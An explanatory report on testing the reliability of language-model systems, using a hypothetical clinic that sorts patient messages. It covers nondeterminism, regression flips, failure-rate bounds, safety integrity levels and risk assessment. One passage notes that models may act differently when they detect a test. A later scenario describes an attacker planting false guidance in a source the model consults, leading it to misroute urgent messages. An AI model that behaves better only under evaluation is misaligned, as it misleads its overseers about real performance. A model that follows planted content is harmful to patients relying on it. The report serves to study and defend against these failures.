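An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, often using tools such as a search engine or a database, and a difference in one step can affect all the later ones. Atil and colleagues calculate that if each of four steps is stable 95% of the time, the whole sequence is stable only 81% of the time. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B answered 20 questions five times each at temperature 0. It took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the same sequence every time.

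The information an agent's tools return can also change between runs. Suppose the clinic's system looked up each patient's medical record before sorting the message. By the time the engineer repeated Monday's message, a nurse might have added a diagnosis of heart disease, and the model would be working from different information. Search results can change even when the documents stay the same. When Suzuki rebuilt a widely used search index from the same data, the results changed for three of 33 searches. To reproduce an agent's failure, engineers need a record of what each tool returned so they can give the agent the same results again.

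### What enforced determinism offers

Batch-invariant software takes longer to run. In the test by Thinking Machines Lab, a small model took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts, compared with 26 seconds normally. The penalty was 18% in Suzuki's test, but it depends heavily on how the server is used. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could reduce the speed of a whole batch by 56%. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a way to keep the standard software by always processing batches of the same size, which wastes computing power when there are few requests.

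A mode labelled "deterministic" may not cover everything the server does. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested these modes in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models. The tests varied the batch size, how the server divided up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. vLLM's mode passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but both programs failed some comparisons of every kind with Gemma 3 4B. The tests compared raw scores, so some mismatches would not have changed any words. Qin and colleagues also built a system with a machine-checked proof of determinism, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

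If deterministic mode works, the engineer can replay Monday's message and get Monday's output. The mode must already have been on that Monday, and the clinic must have kept the message, the standing instructions, the settings and any tool results. Switching the mode on afterwards would give a repeatable answer, but that answer might be correct and so fail to reproduce the error.

The engineer can also change one thing at a time, such as deleting "since breakfast", and any difference in the output must come from that change. When Suzuki moved the deterministic system to another model of chip, the label changed in 30 of the 650 cases where the prompt was identical. A second machine with the new chip gave exactly the same results as the first, which confirmed that the type of chip caused the changes.

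Regression tests, which repeat old cases after a change to check that everything still works, also become simpler. Each case needs only one run, and any new failure comes from the change.

A deterministic system can still give a wrong output, and its response to one wording is little guide to its response to another. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared exact repeats with slightly altered prompts at temperature 0. For GPT-4o mini, the share of distinct outputs rose from 24% with exact repeats to 57% with altered prompts. Many of those differences may have been harmless, but a message that passes every time could still fail when a patient words it slightly differently.

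Patients rarely send exactly the same message twice, so the clinic would benefit from determinism mainly when investigating failures and testing repairs. For deterministic output, it would probably need an open-weight model on a server that it or its supplier controls, because commercial services currently don't guarantee it (*GYROval*, 2026).

### How many clean runs a repair needs

Without determinism, the engineer should first measure how often the old system fails on the saved message. Suppose it fails in 10 of 500 runs, or 2%. If a repair made no difference, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure would be 0.98ⁿ. After 50 runs this is still 36%, so 50 clean runs would be weak evidence that the repair worked. The chance first drops below 5% at 149 runs.

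For a failure rate *p* on one input, and a chance *a* that an unchanged system passes the test, the number of runs must be at least:

**n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)**, rounded up.

| Failure rate before the repair | Clean runs for less than a 5% chance of passing unchanged | Clean runs for less than a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 50 | 149 | 228 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
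| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For rare failures, the values in the 5% column are close to three divided by the failure rate, so a failure ten times rarer needs about ten times as many runs. Suzuki's five runs a day were too few to show that any label was stable. If a label had a 45% chance of changing on each run, all five runs would still match about 5% of the time.

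The 2% is an estimate. Ten failures in 500 runs are also compatible with a true rate of about 1%, so a cautious engineer would plan for that rate and do 299 runs. The engineer should also choose the number of runs beforehand, because anyone who keeps testing an unchanged system will eventually see 149 clean runs in a row.

A system can pass the test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the repair had only reduced the rate from 2% to 0.5%, the system would still have a 47% chance of completing 149 runs without a failure. The probability that the repair worked also depends on how likely it was to work before the test, so 149 clean runs alone don't establish a 95% chance that it did.

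The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions match those in real use. If the message fails only when the server is busy, 149 runs on a quiet night may provide little more evidence than one run. The engineer should spread the runs over different times and days, and alternate between the old and the repaired system. If the old system also stops failing, something other than the repair has changed.

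These runs are affordable for a short message. Suzuki estimated that the commercial tests cost $1,291 for at least 9,800 requests, some with prompts about 500,000 characters long. But the runs cover only one message, so the engineer should also test reworded versions, such as "my chest has been tight all morning", and a few messages about chest straps to check for new false alarms. The failure rate across all messages has to be measured separately.

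### Failures that a repair creates

Retraining a model to repair one failure can cause others, because it changes parameters that the model uses for every message. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) explains that neural networks cannot be divided into separate functions, which makes traditional regression testing infeasible. An engineer cannot work out which old cases a change might affect and test only those.

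Researchers call a case a "negative flip" when the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. Suppose the clinic's supplier retrains the model on more messages about tight chests, then runs both versions once, in deterministic mode, on the same 2,000 urgent messages.

| | New version catches it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version caught it** | 1,972 | 8 |
| **Old version missed it** | 12 | 8 |

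The number of misses falls from 20 to 16, so the supplier could fairly report an improvement. But the new version misses eight messages that the old one caught. If all eight describe shortness of breath, the repair may have replaced one danger with another.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips, which are questions or tasks that the old version of a model gets right and the new version gets wrong. They studied six updates to open-weight models, and every update improved average accuracy. The old versions solved between 43 and 125 of a set of programming tasks, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the tasks its predecessor had solved. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, while the newer Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

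Sheng and Lu ran each question once per model, at temperature 0. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each question ten times at temperature 0.7 to separate real changes from chance. Accuracy on 2,000 questions rose from 37.0% with Llama 3 to 38.6% with Llama 3.1. Yet the new version did reliably worse on 10% or 14% of the questions, depending on which of the paper's two inconsistent counts is correct. The higher count exceeded what Cacioli got by randomly shuffling the version labels. For the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the number of worse results was within the range that shuffling produced.

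Cacioli also checked how well single runs at temperature 0 detected the changes between the two Llama versions. These runs missed 42% of the questions on which the chance of a correct answer had reliably changed, and about a quarter of the changes they did show were within normal variation. If the system will use random sampling in service, the supplier should therefore run each regression test several times, even if the system also has a deterministic mode for investigations.

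These experiments compared general updates from model developers. A small amount of retraining to repair one failure might cause fewer negative flips, but *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the overall improvement was small, which is some reason for caution.

Keeping the old model as a fallback helps only to a limited extent. Sheng and Lu used the old version for the 10% of questions that seemed most at risk of a negative flip. This repaired some flips but lost some of the new version's correct answers, and only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain.

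The clinic's supplier should keep a permanent set of messages that earlier versions sorted correctly, with extra examples of strokes, breathing problems and drug reactions. After each retraining, a nurse should read every message in the set that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If any describes a possible stroke, the clinic should keep the old version and add a written rule for tight chests instead.

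## Measuring how often the system fails

A regression test can show that the clinic's system still catches messages it caught before, but not how many other urgent messages it misses. To measure that, the clinic needs a sample of messages like those its patients write, and a correct answer for each. It must also account for chance in which messages end up in the sample.

### The rule of three

Suppose the clinic tests *n* urgent messages, chosen independently, and the system misses each with probability *p*. As with repeated runs of one message, the chance of a test with no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

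(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

**p ≈ 3 / n**

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in *n* independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that its system misses fewer than 0.1% of urgent messages, the clinic would need about 3,000 urgent messages without a miss, which is 18 months of traffic. As with the clean runs after a repair, passing this test does not by itself make it 95% probable that the true rate is below 0.1%.

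Finding the 3,000 urgent messages is harder than running the test. They would arrive among 300,000 messages, and the important ones to find are those the system wrongly put in the routine queue. If the routine queue receives nearly 200,000 messages a year and 20 of them are urgent, a random check of 2,000 would have only about an 18% chance of including at least one of the 20. But the staff eventually answer every message, so they could record each urgent one they find in the routine queue.

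The nurses' error rate also has to be lower than the failure rate the clinic wants to measure. If they had wrongly labelled one in 200 test messages as urgent, a perfect system would seem to miss 0.5% of them. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) calls the correctness of labels one of the most pressing issues in many practical applications.

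### Tests that include some misses

A system that misses 1% of urgent messages has practically no chance of catching all of 3,000 urgent messages. The clinic's contract is less strict and allows a miss rate of 1.5%. When a test includes misses, the 3 in the rule must be replaced by a larger number.

| Misses in the test | 95% upper bound | Bound for 2,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 0.15% |
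| 1 | 4.7 / n | 0.24% |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 0.53% |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | 0.85% |
| 20 | 29.1 / n | 1.45% |
| 21 | 30.2 / n | 1.51% |

The supplier could therefore show compliance with a year's 2,000 urgent messages if the system missed 20 or fewer. But a system with a true miss rate of 1% would miss 20 on average, so it would fail this test about 44% of the time by chance. With 6,000 messages, the system could miss up to 74 and still pass, and one with a true miss rate of 1% would pass about 97% of the time. The clinic would take three years to receive that many urgent messages, so the supplier would probably have to collect them from several similar clinics.

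Kläs and colleagues give a similar calculation for a car that must recognise stop signs. They allow it to overlook at most 0.2% of signs and ask for 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. In a test of 100,000 images, a system exactly at the limit would overlook 200 on average. To pass, a system has to overlook fewer than 149.

### New messages and repeated runs

When labelled messages are scarce and the model's outputs vary, the supplier can run each message many times, but this helps only up to a point. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The score then varies because another sample would have contained easier or harder questions, and because another run might have given different answers to the same ones. Repeated runs reduce only the second source of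 variation.

For a test of *n* messages with *K* runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

**Var(mean) = (V + W / K) / n**

*V* is the variance in the chance of a miss across messages, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same message. The square root of the result is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average.

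Suppose 98% of the clinic's urgent messages are easy and the system never misses them, while it misses each of the other 2% half the time. The overall miss rate is 1%. *V* is 0.02 × 0.5² − 0.01², or 0.0049, and *W* is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.005.

| Test | Total runs | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 messages, once each | 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 messages, twice each | 2,000 | 0.27 |
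| 1,000 messages, 10 times each | 10,000 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 messages, 100 times each | 100,000 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 messages, once each | 10,000 | 0.10 |

Running the same 1,000 messages ten times reduces the standard error by about a quarter, while running 10,000 different messages once each reduces it by two thirds. Repetition gives the clinic a precise estimate of how the system handles these 1,000 messages. But the sample might by chance contain 12 or 28 difficult messages instead of the expected 20, and repeats cannot correct that. If the system is deterministic, *W* is zero and repeats do not reduce the standard error.

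A supplier that runs 300 messages ten times each would be wrong to claim 3,000 tests under the rule of three. For a deterministic system, 300 messages without a failure give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, however often the supplier repeats them.

If the model gives its label as a single word and the supplier can read the probability of that word, Miller recommends using the probability as the score. This eliminates *W* with one run per message. He advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise. In his example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions of a true-or-false test. At temperature 0, the model gets some questions right every time and the others wrong every time. *W* disappears, but *V* triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so a single run is no more precise and repeating it no longer helps. Lowering the temperature can also change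 the average score. In another of Miller's examples, the average rises from 67% to 75%, which would be misleading if customers used the model at the original temperature.

Related questions cause a similar problem. Miller calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. The simple formula gave 0.44 points. Accounting for a model's tendency to do well or badly on a whole passage raised this to 1.34, so the test gave only as much information as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. The clinic would have the same problem if many of its test messages came from a few patients with long-running complaints.

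Comparing two models takes fewer messages if both are tested on the same ones, because a message that is hard for one is often hard for the other. In the supplier's regression test on 2,000 urgent messages, the retrained model caught 12 that the old model had missed and missed eight that the old model had caught, a net improvement of 0.2 percentage points. The standard error is √20 / 2,000, or 0.22 points, compared with 0.30 points if the supplier had used a separate sample for each model. The true change could still be from about 0.2 points worse to 0.6 points better, so the test does not show that retraining reduced the miss rate.

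### Succeeding every time

An average score can hide how consistently a system succeeds. Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 groups, each with one original question and three close variants. The researchers ran every question six times on each of 18 models.

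The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. For the same five models, this estimate averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The measure is strict because one wrong answer can cut a group's score by two thirds. If a model is right in five of six runs on one question, the chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all correct is only one third.

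If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would succeed 16 times in a row only about 61% of the time. The real scores are higher because failures are concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, which deterministic outputs would not fix, and the rest came from questions on which its answers varied.

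Failing one question in a group was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. For the 12 best models, the correlation within groups was between 0.09 and 0.20. By the usual formula for related samples, four variants are then worth about 2.5 to 3 unrelated questions. Testers therefore learn more from new wordings of a message than from repeated runs, but less than from new messages. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which makes using one model to check another less promising.

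The 86% can't be used to estimate how any of these models would do at the clinic, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, which makes the set harder for models than ordinary use. Also, about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and the clinic's system accepts only text. On groups without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

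Whether the single-try score or the stricter one matters depends on how the system is used. A patient with chest pain usually sends one message, so the clinic should keep its limit on the ordinary miss rate. An agent that has to complete 16 steps without a mistake should be judged by something closer to the stricter measure. A small difference in single-try accuracy can become a large one on that measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on 16 in a row.

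### Rates too low to test

The rule of three also shows why testing cannot support the strictest safety targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. They calculated that a test of one unit would take, on average, more than a million years to produce a failure, and a test of 10,000 units would still take 114 years.

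There is a practical reason for such targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that if a critical system fails once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

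Engineers can repair each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement, but Littlewood and Strigini show that the returns diminish. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130, but the total testing time rose from 22 times that average to 70 times. Testing takes longer because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to six experimental programs and estimated that, even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug before each program met the aircraft target would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

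Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, their testing time falls from a million years to 16 months. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, but it describes the clinic well. By the rule of three, showing that the system meets the SIL 1 limit of one miss in about 23,000 urgent messages would require testing about 68,000 without a miss. At one message a second, the test would take 19 hours. But the clinic would need 34 years to receive 68,000 urgent messages, and a nurse would have to confirm each one.

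The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation when a system is in continuous use. For software to count as proven in use, Braband and Schäbe cite a minimum of 3 million hours of failure-free operation for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The two figures come from different ends of the failure-rate bands in IEC 61508.

| Level | Most dangerous failures allowed per hour | Failure-free hours by the rule of three | Years for one installation |
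|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

The SIL 4 figure matches the most lenient rate in its band, while the SIL 1 figure matches the strictest rate in its band and would be enough for SIL 2. Braband and Schäbe find that such records are hard to accumulate in practice, and conclude that assessors will have to analyse the model itself. A supplier with 1,000 identical installations could collect 3 million hours in about four months, but only if every installation ran the same version in similar conditions and somebody noticed every dangerous failure.

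Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made far longer simulated tests feasible since their 1993 paper. They find that confidence in the results then depends on other questions, such as whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that judges the answers is correct. The lowest failure rate that testing can support depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can gather, so they reject the common reading of their work that testing can never support a claim below one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

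### Driverless cars, ten years on

Driverless cars are a rare example of a test on this scale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts the American death rate at roughly one per 100 million miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock, also at RAND, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, for which the rule of three gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Smith's *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (2018) quotes Kalra and Paddock's estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had by then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

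Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so it would have passed 275 million in July. Kalra and Paddock's condition also requires that nobody died, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's published comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it does not show whether Waymo met the condition.

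The evidence on serious crashes is much stronger than the evidence on deaths. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 95% fewer, and it implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even the 95% upper bound for three events, about 0.03 per million miles, is far below the human rate. Because serious crashes are more common than deaths, about 14 million miles without one would have been enough to show that the cars were no worse than human drivers.

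These figures come from the company but are based on federally required crash reports. An independent study in July 2026, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Both results apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. The human figures in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The total also combines miles driven by successive software versions, so it is weaker evidence about the newest one.

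The clinic can also measure something more frequent than serious injuries. It would need seven and a half years without a serious injury to show that the true rate was below 0.4 a year, but it can count 20 misses in one year. To estimate injuries from misses, it has to assume that about one miss in 50 still leads to a serious injury, just as a claim about deaths based on Waymo's serious crashes assumes a steady ratio of deaths to serious crashes.

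### Adding earlier evidence

A supplier rarely knows nothing about a system before testing it, and Bayesian methods can take this into account. They start with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and revise it in light of the test results. Littlewood and Strigini do this for a program that has run for a time *t₀* without failing. If the observer began with no useful knowledge, the probability that the program survives for a further time *t* is:

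**R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

Setting *t* equal to *t₀* gives one half. After 3,000 urgent messages without a miss, the clinic would have an even chance of getting through another 3,000, and about a 91% chance of getting through another 300. A more optimistic prior would improve these figures. But Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who claims an even chance of surviving a million hours after testing for 1,000 must have practically believed the claim before the test began.

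Their formula requires the observer to choose a full prior probability distribution, which few people could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the observer to state only a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. It then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement.

Suppose the clinic wants to rule out miss rates above *B*. In the least favourable case, a good system is only just good, with a miss rate of exactly ε, and a bad one is only just above *B*, where it has its best chance of passing unnoticed. After *n* urgent messages without a miss, the probability that the miss rate is no higher than *B* is then at least:

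**θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − B)ⁿ]**

The table takes ε as one miss in 10,000 and *B* as one in 1,000.

| Prior probability that the system is good (θ) | Clean messages needed for a 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

Someone who is already 90% sure therefore needs only about five months of traffic instead of 18, but the 90% needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula that could justify that figure. If a development method has succeeded in all *m* earlier projects, and nobody knew anything about the method beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*m* + 1) / (*m* + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. But the clinic's supplier would have to show that all eight systems missed fewer than one urgent message in 10,000, and that the new one is the same kind of product. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody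 has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

The method is conservative only about the parts of the prior that the assessor leaves open. If θ is too high, the answer will be too optimistic. This simple form also requires a test without misses. After a single miss, the least favourable prior would put the whole 90% on a miss rate of zero, which the miss rules out, so the method would guarantee nothing. The clinic would have to specify more of its prior to conclude anything. For a system with a miss rate of about 1%, the clinic is better off just counting misses.

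### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

Counting failures treats every correct answer alike, although some are much closer to being wrong than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the probability that the model will produce an unwanted output for each test input. They do this either by sampling many times or by reading the probabilities the model calculates. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to a much larger number of inputs.

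The extrapolation relies on a pattern in the highest failure probabilities. If *p* is the highest probability among *N* inputs, −ln *p* tends to shrink by the same proportion each time *N* grows tenfold. Suppose the clinic tests 1,000 messages that plainly report trouble breathing, and the system marks them all urgent. The worst message still had a 5% chance of going to the routine queue. The tenth worst had a 1% chance, which is roughly what we would expect for the worst message in a sample of 100. So −ln *p* falls from 4.6 for 100 messages to 3.0 for 1,000, a drop of about 35%.

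| Number of messages | −ln p for the worst message | Its chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 5% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 14% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.3 | 28% (forecast) |

The forecast is also useful at temperature 0, where the system misses a message only if "routine" is the more probable label. On this trend, the first miss would come after about 2.5 million messages. With random sampling, the clinic could expect misses much sooner, because many small chances add up. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when no single input had a high probability of failure.

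The method was tested mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models and up to 100,000 computer-generated requests for each substance. When it used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates matter more for safety, and they made up 34% of its forecasts of the worst request, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones.

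A factor of ten is a wide margin for a contract, but a forecast with that margin may still show whether a problem will appear in the first month or only after many years. The forecasts depend on only ten inputs, so an unusual sample can distort them. If the sample contains no message of the most dangerous kind, its highest values will not reflect that danger. Jones and colleagues also checked the method only up to deployments about 1,000 times larger than the test, and the clinic's extrapolation to 2.5 million goes beyond that range.

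### When a measured rate stops applying

All these calculations assume that the test messages come from the same source as the messages in use. A new illness could double the clinic's misses without any change to the system, as in the earlier example, and a confidence interval does not cover that risk. Kläs and colleagues suggest making a separate allowance for inputs outside the stated limits of use. They assume the worst, that the system fails on all of them:

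**overall rate ≤ tested rate × (1 − s) + s**

Here *s* is the share of inputs that fall outside the limits. If half a percent of the clinic's urgent messages fell outside them, perhaps because patients had started writing partly in Polish, the system could miss only about 1.0% of the rest and still meet the contract's overall maximum of 1.5%. That half a percent would use up the whole margin between the system's measured rate and the contract's maximum. Statistics alone usually cannot supply *s*, so Kläs and colleagues combine past data with cautious expert estimates.

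The assumption fails more badly when people look for failures on purpose. The measured rate is an average over the messages patients normally send, but an attacker will pick inputs on which the system fails and can keep trying until one works. Jones and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt to the model's answers, although real attackers adapt. Patients at the clinic may learn that the word "chest" gets a same-day reply and start adding it to requests for repeat prescriptions, which is more likely than anyone hiding an urgent message. The false alarm rate measured before release would then be too low, and staff would have less time for messages that are really urgent.

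A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that newer Claude models more often generated statements that they were being tested. If a model makes fewer mistakes when it detects a test, its score will be better than its performance in use, and a larger test will only measure the wrong rate more precisely. The clinic can reduce this risk by using real messages, including their spelling mistakes, and sending them through the same web form with the same standing instructions as in normal use.

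## Judging risks that have no measurable rate

The clinic can count missed messages because they happen about 20 times a year. It can't count sabotage, which may never have happened at a similar clinic, or the mistakes of a model its supplier has not yet built. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) distinguishes risk from uncertainty, which arises when nobody can reliably estimate how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, or both. For example, people may know that advanced AI can help with some tasks in a cyberattack but not how much more frequent or severe attacks will become.

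The clinic still has to decide what to do about such harms. It can estimate the risk by breaking it into steps that are easier to judge, or it can look for precautions that make sense without an estimate.

### How nuclear engineers estimate rare accidents

Serious damage to a reactor core is too rare for a plant's owner to measure its rate. Nuclear engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which divides an accident into steps and estimates the probability of each. According to Ziosi and colleagues, PRA combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and maps what could follow. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works back to its possible causes.

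In an invented example, a plant loses its outside power supply once every 20 years and then needs at least one of two backup generators to cool the reactor. Each generator fails to start one time in 50, so both fail by coincidence one time in 2,500. Contaminated fuel in their shared tank stops both one time in 1,000. If neither generator starts, the operators fail to restore power in time on one occasion in five. The yearly chance of core damage by this route is then about:

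**0.05 × (0.0004 + 0.001) × 0.2 = 0.000014**, or once in 71,000 years.

Nobody could confirm this figure by waiting, but engineers can check most of its parts against records of power cuts and generator tests. They can also use the calculation to decide what to change. The shared tank accounts for about 70% of the risk, so adding a second tank would reduce the risk more than improving the generators.

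A full assessment adds up all the accidents that engineers can foresee. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, write the total risk per year as:

**R = Σ fᵢ cᵢ**

Here *fᵢ* is the number of times a year that event *i* happens, and *cᵢ* is the harm it does each time. Any event missing from the list counts as zero. Gutfraind and Bier therefore find PRA useful when engineers know the possible outcomes and mainly lack their probabilities. They consider it impractical for systems built on language models, which are too new and complex for anyone to list everything that could go wrong, particularly if an attacker adapts to the defences.

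### An adaptation for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) accept in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that the nuclear method needs changing. Unlike a power grid, a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, and a new release may behave differently from the version that engineers assessed. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore trace the risk outside the model, from something the system can do to the harm that results.

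Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they ask what would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from things the system does badly, such as giving wrong medical advice, and from things it does well, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email. They then write out a chain of events linking the system to the harm, working forwards from the system or backwards from the harm.

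The assessors place each scenario on a six-level scale of severity and a nine-level scale of likelihood. The likelihood scale runs from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 at the top to odds beyond 1:10¹² at the bottom. To choose a level, they can split the likelihood into steps:

**P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)**

Team members make their estimates separately. If the estimates differ widely, the members compare their reasons and may revise them. This procedure is adapted from the Delphi technique for consulting experts. If they still disagree, the team uses the highest reasonable estimate to avoid understating the risk. A spreadsheet then converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9 and reports the highest level in each group.

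Taking the highest level prevents a serious scenario from being averaged out by milder ones, but it hides how many scenarios there are. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is almost 10%, yet the summary would show the same level as for one scenario. A larger team is also more likely to include a pessimist, so two systems assessed by different teams may be hard to compare. Readers can correct for some of this by checking the full log, which lists every scenario with its assumptions.

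Specialists in high-risk fields who reviewed the framework liked how it broke scenarios into steps, and asked for exercises to calibrate the assessors beforehand. An assessor is well calibrated if, for example, about one in ten of the events they rate at 10% happens. The exercises have to use questions with known answers, because nobody can check a forecast of one in a million within a career.

### Carrying the experts' ranges through a chain

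In one of the framework's scenarios, an attacker plants a misleading document in a collection that an AI system consults. Suppose the clinic's model looked up medical guidance in an online library before sorting each message. The clinic asks several experts how likely it is that, within a year, somebody plants false guidance and a patient is seriously injured as a result. Each estimate in the table assumes that the steps above it have happened.

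| Step | Lowest estimate | Middle estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody plants false guidance about an urgent symptom | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| The model follows it and marks urgent messages routine | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 |
| A patient suffers a serious injury before staff notice | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| **Whole chain** | **1 in 1,000,000** | **1 in 10,000** | **1 in 100** |

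The highest result is 10,000 times the lowest, although the experts never differ by more than a factor of 100 on a single step. These extremes assume that the estimates for all three steps are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel out. The three ranges extend from their middle values by factors of 10, 2 and 5, or 1, 0.30 and 0.70 in powers of ten. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors follow a bell curve on this logarithmic scale, the combined range extends by:

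**√(1² + 0.30² + 0.70²) ≈ 1.26** powers of ten, which is a factor of about 18.

The chance of an injury would then lie between about 1 in 180,000 and 1 in 550, still a factor of more than 300. The errors may well be related. For example, an expert who overrates attackers will probably overestimate both the chance that somebody plants a document and the chance that it fools the model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

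A range this wide can still settle some decisions. If one miss in 50 causes a serious injury, the clinic's ordinary misses cause 0.4 serious injuries a year. The highest estimate for false guidance is 0.01 a year if each incident injures one patient, so the clinic should work on ordinary misses first. But the clinic could not tell from the estimate whether false guidance matters more than a fault expected to injure 0.001 patients a year, because that rate falls inside the range.

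The experts in the table disagree most about whether anyone would plant a document, so the clinic should investigate that step next. If a security review settled that step at 1 in 100, the range for the whole chain would shrink from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100.

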